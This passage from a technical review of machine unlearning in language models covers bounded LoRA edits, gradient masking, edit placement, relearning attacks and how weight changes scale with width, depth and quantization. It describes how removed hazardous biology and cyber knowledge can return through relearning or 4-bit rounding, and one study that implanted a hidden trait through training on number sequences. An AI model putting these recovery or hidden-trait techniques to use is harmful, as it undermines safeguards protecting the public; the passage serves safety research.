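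Garg's team extend the argument to earlier layers, but less convincingly. Their proof requires the signal travelling back through the network to stay above some fixed level, and their stated conditions only keep it above zero. The theorems also cover only pure gradient ascent. The evidence for gradient ascent with retain training comes from an experiment with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, in which the length of the gradient grew to about 100,000 during 1,000 steps of LoRA training.

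### A ceiling on each weight

Their remedy bounds the edit directly. Garg and colleagues pass each entry of LoRA's low-rank product, $AB^{\top}$, through a bounded function $\phi$ in the feed-forward layers, where they found the worst growth:

$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^{\top}), \qquad \phi(u) = \tanh(u) \;\text{ or }\; \sin(100\,u).$$

No entry of the added matrix can then exceed 1 in size, however large $A$ and $B$ become. This is a very loose limit on how far each weight can move, since it allows a typical weight of 0.02 to change by 50 times its size.

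They tested the method on TOFU, where Phi-1.5 had to forget a tenth of the invented authors. Forget quality here is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. A value near zero means the test easily distinguishes the two models.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.00 |
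| Gradient ascent + retain training, LoRA | $1 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.28 |
| The same, bounded by tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The same, bounded by sine | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| ME+GD, LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The gradients stayed between about 10 and 100 with the sine function, and the bound clearly prevented the collapse. But the last row of Garg and colleagues' table contradicts their claim of an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest earlier method. ME+GD trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget text. This goal has a natural limit, because uncertainty is highest when every token has the same probability. The test finds no difference from the retrained model at either 0.79 or 0.94, so bounding the loss may work as well as bounding the weights. The bound also doesn't explain the gap between the sine and tanh versions, since it is the same in both. The sine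 function raises the rank of the edit, which may have helped.

A bound this loose keeps training stable but doesn't keep the damage small. On the MUSE news articles, the sine version lowered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's knowledge of the forgotten news from 63.9 to 5.2, far below the retrained model's 33.1. Its knowledge of the retained news fell from 55.2 to 42.1, while the retrained model scored 55.0. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the paper reports forget quality on TOFU as 0.85 to 0.92 in its text but 0.42 to 0.48 in its table, so those results can't show whether the method works better or worse in large models.

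### How an edit reaches other facts

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) looked at what happens when a model is made to unlearn a single fact, that the capital of France is Paris. Many different changes would make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could lose the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is".

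Sondej and Yang compared the weight update for one fact with the updates for others in Llama-3.2-1B. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the loss on facts $a$ and $b$. A small step $\eta g_a$ raises the loss on $a$ by about $\eta \lVert g_a \rVert_2^2$ and changes the loss on $b$ by about $\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. If the gradients are equally long, the ratio of the change on $b$ to the change on $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is the figure Sondej and Yang report.

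| Statement | Effect, relative to the Paris fact |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| Facts about what salt and diamond contain | 7–10% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |

An earlier measurement of the same kind gave about 75% for Italy and Rome. The update affects a different fact in the same English wording far more than it affects the same fact in Russian or Portuguese. It therefore does too much and too little at once, and making it larger or smaller would not correct that. (These figures describe the direction of one small step. They don't measure how much a model has forgotten about Spain after a full course of unlearning.)

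The cause lies in how training computes an update. For one token, the change to a weight matrix is the product of the activation $x$ that enters the layer and the gradient $g$ that comes back to it:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g x^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W x' = -\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x')$$

for any other input $x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ are equally long and the cosine between them is 0.9, the layer's output for $x'$ changes by 90% as much as its output for $x$. Sentences about the capitals of France and Spain produce very similar activations, so an update computed from one changes the model's answer to the other.

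### Changing only the weights that do no harm

Most methods accept this damage and train on the retain set to repair it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to avoid it with a rule they call disruption masking. For each weight, they compare the gradient of the unlearning loss, $g_u$, with the gradient of the retain loss, $g_r$:

$$g = m\, g_u, \qquad m = 1 \;\text{ when }\; g_u\, g_r > 0, \;\text{ and }\; m = 0 \;\text{ when it is not.}$$

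A mask lets a weight change only if the change that promotes forgetting also lowers the retain loss. For example, suppose three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and retain gradients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. Without the mask, a small step $\eta$ raises the retain loss by $0.01\eta$. The mask freezes the second weight, whose gradients have opposite signs, and the same step then lowers the retain loss by $0.11\eta$ while keeping 76% of the progress on forgetting. In practice, the two gradients have the same sign for about half of the weights. The method uses a running average of recent retain gradients because a single batch of retain text poorly represents everything the model must keep.

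Besides the mask, MUDMAN uses two other techniques. It trains a copy of the model on the forget set and computes the unlearning gradient on that copy. The reasoning is that ordinary unlearning soon makes the unwanted knowledge inactive, so gradients no longer target it, and retraining the copy reactivates it. MUDMAN also divides the unlearning gradient by its own length, so that the updates don't shrink late in the process. For a 14-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on the forgotten text after relearning from 4.80 to 8.51. It also makes the size of the edit easy to bound, because if each unlearning step has a length of at most $\alpha$, then $T$ steps move the weights by at most $\alpha T$, apart from any training on the retain set. NPO protects the model by letting the updates shrink, whereas MUDMAN keeps their size constant and relies on the mask for protection.

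Sondej and colleagues tested the method on three models with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. One task was to forget how to write Python but keep ordinary English, and the other was to forget molecular biology, tested with the WMDP biology questions. They ran hundreds of trials for each method to find its best settings, each ending with a fixed amount of relearning. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, and most of the improvement came from the mask. The full version of TAR might have done better, because they removed its first stage, which adds noise to the internal representations, to make the comparison clean.

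Their illustration of the mask arguably makes unlearning without it look worse than it needs to. In the run without the mask, the retain loss rises so far that the model would be of little use. A lower unlearning rate would give the retain training more time to repair the damage, though the run would take much longer. The illustration is therefore better evidence that masking saves computation than that unlearning without it must ruin a model. The main comparisons don't have this problem, because they excluded any trial in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05 or the MMLU score fell by more than a point.

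A more serious weakness is that accuracy on WMDP questions fell less than the large rise in loss on biology text would suggest. The training text was general molecular biology, which overlaps little with the hazardous facts in the questions, and the mask may still have let through changes aimed at broad features of biological writing. The only attack tested was further training on the forget set, which MUDMAN also simulates during unlearning, so a different attack might recover more of the removed knowledge.

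Sondej and Yang later found that a mask on individual weights misses much of the harm. Since an update is the product of an activation and a gradient, the damage runs along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. When they masked individual weights, the damage to the Madrid fact was still 33% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns cut this to 5%. Their CIR method goes further by finding the directions that activations and gradients share across many texts and removing them before computing the update.

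Sondej and Yang found that CIR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions, measured after relearning, by 80 times as much as the best earlier method they tried. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because it implies that the earlier method's lasting reduction was about one percentage point or less. CIR also did far less harm to the rest of the model. They stopped it when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and let the other methods continue until it had risen by 3%. In a separate set of 50 runs, they found that later training could usually reverse only the forgetting that occurred after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%.

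### Placement against distance

If selective edits last longer, a selectivity score should predict relearning better than weight distance does. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. (They are not the Chen team that compared ways of fine-tuning.) They were challenging the finding by Siddiqui's team that image classifiers relearn less when unlearning has moved their weights further.

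Their score starts from how strongly each input of a layer responds to the two kinds of text. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the strength of input $j$ on forget and retain text. The importance of the weight $W_{ij}$ to each is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change of every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

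$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

For example, two weights of size 1 might have inputs of strength 4 and 1 on forget text, and 1 and 4 on retain text. An edit that changes only the first weight scores about 0.94, and an edit that changes both equally scores zero. The size of the edit doesn't affect the score, because a cosine depends only on direction.

The score should predict relearning because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ scales with the strength of input $j$. If retain text barely activates that input, further training on retain text barely moves the weight, so an edit to it persists. The argument is weaker when an attacker also has the forget set, since that text does activate the input.

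For the main test, Chen and colleagues used 30 unlearned models, made by applying five methods to Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, with three sizes of forget set from TOFU. They left out models that unlearning had wrecked. They trained each remaining model on both the forget and retain sets, then measured the rise in extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a text from a short opening. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and that rise. A good predictor of robustness has a value close to −1. The last two columns leave out the team's own unlearning method, in case the score is biased towards it.

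| Models | Weight distance, all | FRAG, all | Weight distance, without own method | FRAG, without own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

This result seems to favor placement strongly, but it comes from only 30 models. Each method supplies six of them, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, the 95% range around −0.78 would run from about −0.58 to −0.89.

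The paper's published figures do not support the correlation of −0.74 for FRAG. The paper lists the distance, the score and the amount of relearning for each model. For the 24 models without the team's own method, those figures reproduce the −0.10 for weight distance exactly, but they give only about −0.30 for FRAG. Rounding in the printed scores could bring that to −0.38 at most. The team may have used another version of the score for the correlations.

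Most of the FRAG score's success comes from separating two kinds of edit. Dense methods, such as NPO and RMU, make small changes to nearly all the weights they train, and their scores are all close to zero. Pruning methods set a few weights to zero and score far higher. Chen's team acknowledge that FRAG ranks dense methods only coarsely. Among the 18 dense models, the printed figures give a correlation of about +0.09, so the score doesn't predict which of them will relearn least. That limits its use, because most unlearning methods are dense.

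### Evidence from the edits themselves

The paper's controlled comparisons are more persuasive than its correlations. In one, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, moving them a distance of about 404, close to the 443 for their own unlearning method. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2% and did not rise after further training. The noisy model had forgotten very little, so it had little to relearn. It still looks robust when judged by weight distance and relearning, so weight distance can't be used to distinguish such an edit from successful unlearning.

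Their unlearning method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), sets a small share of each row's weights to zero. It ranks the weights in a row by their importance to forget text, minus a penalty for importance to retain text, plus a bonus for large weights so that the edit has some effect. An older method, selective pruning, instead removes whole neurons according to how active they are on the two kinds of text. These results are for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model after it unlearned a tenth of TOFU. The last column gives the rise in extraction strength after further training on the retain set alone.

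| Model | Weight distance | Utility | Extraction strength | Rise after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | – | 0.593 | 0.060 | −0.001 |
| Selective pruning, 5% | 120 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.069 |
| FRP, 1% | 78 | 0.520 | 0.107 | 0.041 |
| FRP, 3% | 111 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| FRP, 10% | 178 | 0.143 | 0.038 | 0.026 |

FRP at 1% moved the weights only about two-thirds as far as selective pruning, but the model forgot more, kept more of its utility and relearned less. This suggests that moving the weights further does not by itself reduce relearning. In another comparison, between models matched by utility, RMU's extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP's after training on both the forget and the retain set.

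FRP still damages the rest of the model. At the team's preferred setting of 3%, the model forgets about as much as the retrained model, but its utility is 0.408, compared with 0.593 for the retrained model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning cut the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU left it at 78.2%. The protection also weakens with further training. After ten passes over both the forget and retain sets, the extraction strength of the 1-billion-parameter model had risen to 0.752, compared with 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU.

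### Which directions come back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe where an edit falls using the model's internal representations rather than its individual weights. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation in the representations of forget text, and many minor directions account for the rest.

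Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant directions. When Xiao and colleagues then trained the model to relearn, often more than 90% of the change in those directions disappeared, and much less of the change in the minor ones did. Their explanation approximates the network as linear in its weights. If representations vary along direction $k$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, then after $T$ steps of relearning the share of the change that comes back is about

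$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time 90% of the change in the first has come back, only about 2.3% has come back in the second. The dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, so nearly any related text an attacker uses will push the model back along them. The same features make the fact about Paris hard to separate from the one about Madrid.

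Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the forget loss. The tests used four-choice cybersecurity questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores 25%. The attacker trained the model on 80% of the facts, and the test covered the other 20%. All the methods below start from the same forget loss, which makes the outputs of the feed-forward layers differ from the originals.

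| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| Forget loss alone | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU did little by itself. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which filters out common directions when computing the weight update. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. It also reduced the rise in accuracy during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but this exaggerates the benefit of MCU. CIR alone had pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so about five points of its rise only brought accuracy back to that level.

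To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao's team also removed 32 directions from the middle of the ranking and, separately, 32 random ones. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. Only removing the dominant directions helped. This is better causal evidence than the FRAG correlations because the researchers varied where the edit was made and kept the other settings fixed. They did not test whether changes in the minor directions survive rounding to 4 bits.

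### What is left for a limit on amount

Good placement lets a smaller edit achieve more, but the size of the edit still matters. In the FRP results, using the same rule to prune 10% of the weights instead of 1% moved the weights more than twice as far. It reduced relearning a little further but destroyed most of the model's utility. Once the best-placed weights have been pruned, a larger edit has to use weights that the retained abilities need more.

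A score such as FRAG can't set the size of an edit either, because multiplying or dividing the edit by a thousand leaves the score unchanged. The disruption mask has a similar limitation, because its guarantee that a step lowers the retain loss holds only for small steps and only for the retain text that the developer sampled.

These experiments do suggest measuring a different amount. For one weight matrix, the average effect of an edit on retained text is

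$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\, \lVert \Delta W x \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the activation that retain text produces at that layer. Changes in directions that retain text never uses don't count towards this average, however large they are, while weight distance counts every change equally. A limit on this quantity could therefore allow a large edit in those directions and still protect what the model must keep. It would constrain the edit most where forget and retain text produce similar activations, as sentences about Paris and Madrid do. There, a developer may have to choose between leaving some of the target in place and damaging its neighbours.

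## How the effect of a weight change depends on the width of a network

Developers make language models larger by adding units to each layer (width) and adding more layers (depth). In a wider layer, each output is a sum over more inputs, so the same small change to every weight can have a larger combined effect. Researchers have worked out how weight updates should scale with width, mainly so developers can choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Their results also help show how a limit on weight changes during unlearning would need to change with width.

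### The spectral condition

Take a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, which turns an input vector $x$ into $Wx$. Networks train well when a typical entry of these vectors is around 1 at every width, because the nonlinear functions between layers suit numbers of that size. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, ask for something similar when the weights change: a training step should alter a typical output by an amount that neither explodes nor vanishes as the layer gets wider. They show that this happens if the spectral norm of the update satisfies

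$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2 = c\,\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $c$ does not depend on width. The reason is short. If a typical entry of $x$ is 1, then $x$ has length $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$. The spectral norm is the most that $\Delta W$ can stretch any vector, so

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert_2 \;\leq\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\,\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}} \;=\; c\,\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}.$$

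A vector with $n_{\text{out}}$ entries and length $c\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$ has a typical entry of $c$, whatever the width. In a square layer, which has as many inputs as outputs, an edit with a spectral norm of 0.1 changes a typical output by at most about 0.1, whether the layer has 1,024 units or 8,192.

The upper limit is a useful guide because real updates tend to come close to it. The update from a single token is the product of a gradient and the activation $x$, so it stretches $x$ more than any other vector of the same length. Updates from many examples might cancel out, so Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of updates in image classifiers with 300 units per layer. Effective rank is the squared L2 size (the Euclidean length of all the entries) divided by the squared spectral norm. It stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even when they averaged over large batches of images,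 and the updates still lined up well with the inputs.

Unlearning computes the forgetting update from the forget set, so the spectral norm of a single step mostly measures the step's intended effect. The effect on retained text depends on how similar its activations are to those of the forget set, as with Paris and Madrid. A cap on the spectral norm limits both the damage to retained text and the forgetting.

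### Equal spectral norms, different distances

Suppose two developers each make an edit with a spectral norm of 0.1 to a square layer. One makes a rank-one edit and the other adds random noise. The table also gives the relative change, assuming the original weights are random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width.

| Edit | Width | L2 size | Typical entry | Relative change |
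|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.000098 | 0.31% |
| Rank one | 8,192 | 0.1 | 0.000012 | 0.11% |
| Random | 1,024 | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 5% |
| Random | 8,192 | 4.5 | 0.00055 | 5% |

If a change to an $n \times n$ weight matrix is rank-one and has a spectral norm of 0.1, its L2 size is also 0.1, and a typical entry is $0.1/n$. A random change whose entries have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ has a spectral norm of about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For that norm to be 0.1, $\sigma$ has to be about $0.1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which gives an L2 size of $\sigma n$, or about $0.05\sqrt{n}$.

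As a layer's width $n$ grows, a limit on weight distance can stay the same for a rank-one edit but has to rise with $\sqrt{n}$ to allow a random edit the same effect. An edit's L2 size is its spectral norm times the square root of its effective rank, and the effective rank is 1 for the rank-one edit and about $n/4$ for the random one.

A fixed limit on relative change seems neutral to width for edits that move every weight equally, but it lets rank-one edits have a larger effect in wider layers. A 5% limit would let a rank-one edit reach a spectral norm of 1.6 in the narrower layer and 4.5 in the wider one, compared with about 2 for the original matrix in both. Some training methods make each update proportional to the L2 norm of the weights. Yang and colleagues argue that in a square layer of width $n$, the proportion should instead shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because updates have a low effective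 rank and the weights have a high one.

A limit on how far each weight moves has the opposite problem with noise, because it allows the noise a larger spectral norm in a wider layer. Siddiqui's team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight. In a square layer, that noise would have a spectral norm of about 1.3 at a width of 1,024 and 3.6 at 8,192, though each weight typically moves by the same amount.

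Two edits with the same spectral norm can also do different amounts of damage. The random edit changes the layer's output for almost any input, by about half the maximum set by its spectral norm. The rank-one edit affects only inputs that resemble one particular direction. A random input has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with that direction, so the edit changes the output for that input by about 0.003 in the narrower layer and 0.001 in the wider one. Real activations share many features, so the actual damage would be greater than for random inputs.

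Yang's team also trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 4,096 units to distinguish pictures of aeroplanes from pictures of cars. When they scaled the settings by their rule, the relative changes in the spectral norm and the hidden activations stayed roughly constant as width increased, while the relative change in L2 size fell. The common claim that the weights of wide networks barely move during training can therefore hold for the L2 size but not the spectral norm.

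These networks were learning from scratch, and an unlearning edit might behave differently. Such an edit adds up many steps computed from different texts, so its effective rank could lie anywhere between those of the two examples. The weight distance can stay about the same in wider models if the effective rank does, but it has to grow if the rank grows in proportion to width. Rounding can affect the measured rank by adding many small directions unrelated to the training, so *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares each update with a random matrix of the same shape.

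### Why larger models may move further anyway

Even if a larger model doesn't need a greater weight distance than a smaller one, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) may well move it further. Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ whether its gradient is large or small. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, searched over a range of gradient sizes and found steps of up to about 1.2 times the learning rate.

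If Adam moves a weight in the same direction at every step, the weight has moved by about $\eta T$ after $T$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the directions are random, it has moved by about $\eta\sqrt{T}$. The distance across all $N$ weights is therefore between about $\eta\sqrt{T}\sqrt{N}$ and $\eta T\sqrt{N}$, and grows with $\sqrt{N}$ in both cases. A larger model moving further with the same learning rate and number of steps does not show that it needed a larger edit, since Adam would have produced the difference anyway.

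The effect on a layer's outputs can grow even faster. The simplest version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient. For a single token, these signs form a rank-one matrix, so every entry of the update is $\eta$ or $-\eta$ and its spectral norm is $\eta n$. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, that is 0.010 at a width of 1,024 and 0.082 at 8,192, so one step changes the outputs eight times as much in the wider layer. Updates that combine many texts are further from rank-one, which weakens the effect, but it does appear in practice. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) measured Transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) over their first four Adam steps with conventional settings. The changes in the logits and attention scores grew with width, while the changes in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) did not.

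The paper's solution is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for how the initial weights and learning rates should vary with width. Yang's team derive the same rules from the spectral condition. With Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers is proportional to $1/n_{\text{in}}$, but the scaling depends on the optimizer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) writes the learning rate as $\eta n^{-c}$, with $c = 1$ for Adam and $c = 0$ for ordinary gradient descent.

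*Tensor Programs V* gives good evidence that these rules work for training. In a translation experiment, settings copied from a model with a quarter of the width made training diverge under the conventional scheme, but worked well under μP. The researchers also chose settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It did better than the published model of that size on most of the tests reported, and the search for settings took only 7% of the computation of the full training run. (The comparison was not perfect, because the new model also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision.)

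If the same reasoning applies to unlearning, a developer who moves from a width of 1,024 to 8,192 should divide Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers by eight. Each step then has the same effect on a layer's outputs, and the L2 size of the change to each matrix, $\eta n$ per step, also stays fixed. Reusing the original learning rate would make both the edit and its effect larger. The word embeddings do not need the reduction, so lowering the rate for the whole model would be a cruder fix.

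### Does rounding erase more in wider models?

If the change that a rank-one edit makes to each weight shrinks faster with width than the rounding step in quantization does, rounding should erase more of the edit in a wider model. This is an inference from the scaling formulas for rank-one edits, and no one has reported it as a result.

If the largest weight in each rounding group is three times the typical one, the 4-bit rounding step is 0.0117 at a width of 1,024 and 0.0041 at 8,192. This step shrinks by a factor of 2.8, while the typical change to a weight from the rank-one edits above shrinks by a factor of 8, so the share of weights whose rounded value changes falls from 0.83% to 0.29%. For the random edits, the share is about 13% at both widths, so the inference applies only when the effective rank of the edits stays low as models grow.

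The inference is best supported for the 16-bit format bfloat16, because the format represents the original weights exactly and rounding undoes a small change. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) puts the smallest change that survives rounding at 0.2–0.4% of the weight's size. The rank-one edit changes a typical weight by 0.31% in the narrower layer, which is borderline, and by 0.11% in the wider one, which is too little to survive.

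Such losses do occur. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates* examined two late training stages of OLMo, an open language model, in which the relative change was under 0.5%, and found that 39% and 52% of the weights had not changed at all. Rounding can also erase the change at every training step. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning*, a change of 0.00001 cannot alter any bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.004, and 88% of the weights in one part of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, are that large. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training lets small steps add up, but the final rounding can still remove the total change.

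However, the share of unchanged weights overstates how much of the edit is lost. In the experiments in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, only 2.6% of weights still differed from the originals after rounding to bfloat16, but about a third of the edit's L2 norm remained. The weights that still differed had the largest changes, and rounding moved each of them by a whole grid step.

With 4 bits, counting unchanged weights may even point the wrong way. The original weights do not lie on the 4-bit grid, so the few that cross a midpoint preserve the edit's average effect, as in the earlier rounding example. In the rank-one example, about 9 of the 1,024 weights that feed each output change their rounded value, compared with about 24 of 8,192. If the crossings are independent, the random error is about 34% of the average effect in the narrower layer and 20% in the wider one. By this calculation,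 wider layers would preserve the edit better, even though a smaller share of their weights changes. (If the rounding step did not shrink with width at all, about 9 weights would cross at both widths and the error would stay at 34%.)

Masud and Shefa (2026) found some evidence in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* that small edits survive 4-bit rounding on average. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas, which gave Qwen a hidden preference for pandas. They then rounded the original and trained models with two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, and compared the difference between the models before and after rounding. Both methods kept over 99% of the weight change from training along its original direction.

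Yet an edit can survive in the weights and still lose most of its effect. Before rounding, the model named the panda as its favourite animal with a probability of 53–56%, compared with about 17% for control models trained without the preference. NF4 lowered the figure to 28–30% and HQQ raised it to 61–67%, although the rounding errors of the two methods differed in size by only about 4%. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within small groups of weights, the gap between the trained models and the controls ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original size.

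They also trained models on text that openly praised pandas. They stopped after 9 steps instead of 342, by which point the preference was about as strong as in the other models. These models had changed less, yet neither rounding method affected their preference much. This counts against a simple rule that larger edits survive rounding better, but it doesn't show that smaller edits are safer, because the two kinds of training text also differed. The experiment covered only one model size and one harmless preference, and it tested learning instead of unlearning.

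In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain the return of forgotten knowledge in a way that fits this result better. They argue that unlearning leaves the model at a point where its forgetting is fragile, so rounding errors disturb the forgetting even if the edit is still there. Their remedy simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning. In the Harry Potter test, after gradient ascent with a KL penalty, it cut the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 6.2. It also lowered the retain score from 51.3 to 32.2, close to the unlearned model's 33.7 before rounding.

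If this explanation is right, whether the forgetting survives depends on how large the rounding error is compared with the error it can withstand. In the worked example, the rounding error has a spectral norm of about 0.22 at both widths, roughly twice that of the edit. Width would then make a difference only if forgetting in wider models could withstand more or less error.

The inference is therefore plausible for rounding to bfloat16 and doubtful for rounding to 4 bits. A direct test would unlearn the same material in models of several widths, then measure both the share of weights that cross a rounding boundary and how much knowledge returns. The closest measurement is in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which counts the changed weights that cross a 4-bit boundary, but only in one model, Llama-3.2-1B. It finds that more of them cross when the edit is concentrated in a few layers.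 Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but to compare editing a few layers with editing all layers.

*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the harm from 4-bit rounding falls by an average of 34% as models grow from 74 million to 594 million parameters. The study rounded activations as well as weights. It also trained the models with the rounding in place, so they could adapt to it, which a model rounded only after unlearning cannot do.

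### Limits of the theory, and the problem of depth

The spectral condition describes how to train a network so that every layer learns as much as it can without becoming unstable. But a developer who wants to remove one fact has no reason to change a layer as much as stability allows. The theory also does not specify the constant $c$, so the developer must first find a suitable limit at one width, and can then use the theory to predict the limit at another.

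The condition also assumes that the original weights have a spectral norm of about $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$. Models trained with conventional settings may not meet this assumption, and training can change the norms further. A developer can measure the actual spectral norm of each matrix and compare the size of the edit with it, but width is then no longer guaranteed to cancel out. Word embeddings need a separate version of the condition because their input vector has a 1 for a single token and zeros elsewhere, instead of having entries that are all around 1 in size.

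The rules have limits even in training. *Tensor Programs V* warns that they may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the right settings depend on both the amount of data and the size of the model. Unlearning often uses small datasets. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that transferring a learning rate from a small model works mainly early in training, and that the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) must be adjusted for the transfer to work longer.

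Depth has to be considered separately from width, because changes can add up across more layers in a deeper network. In a Transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running total. For blocks that contain two weight matrices, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) requires the product of the matrices' norms at the start of training, adjusted for width, to shrink as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks.

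Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, combine the layers into a single measure. They first multiply each layer's spectral norm by $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}/n_{\text{out}}}$, which removes the effect of width. The modular norm of an edit is then

$$\max\big(s_1 \lVert \Delta W_1 \rVert,\; \dots,\; s_L \lVert \Delta W_L \rVert\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the adjusted norm. The constants $s_1, \dots, s_L$ depend on the architecture and on how much of the total change the developer wants each layer to contribute. For small edits, and inputs of ordinary size, the modular norm is an upper limit on how much the network's output changes. When Large and colleagues used it to scale the updates of small GPT models, the best learning rate stayed roughly the same as they varied the width and the number of blocks.

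Suppose $L$ layers follow one another, none of them amplifies its input, and each contributes an equal share. Then every $s$ equals $L$. If the developer allows a modular norm of 0.1, each layer can have a norm of 0.00625 in a network with 16 layers, but only 0.00125 in one with 80. With square layers and rank-one edits, the total weight distance is at most 0.025 in the shallower network and 0.011 in the deeper one, so the permitted distance falls with depth. This calculation is cautious because it assumes that the changes from all the layers push the output in the same direction. If their directions were unrelated, each layer could change by $0.1/\sqrt{L}$ for the same total effect, and the permitted distance would stay at 0.1 at any depth.

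## Experiments that unlearn in models of different sizes

The scaling rules predict how strongly a given edit will affect a network of a given width, but not how large an edit is needed to make the network forget, because a larger model may store more of the unwanted material, or store it differently. Finding that out takes experiments that remove the same material from models of several sizes, and few exist. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write that they know of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. The existing comparisons mostly measure what the models forget and keep, and only one of those covered here reports how far the weights moved.

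### Larger networks can change more locally

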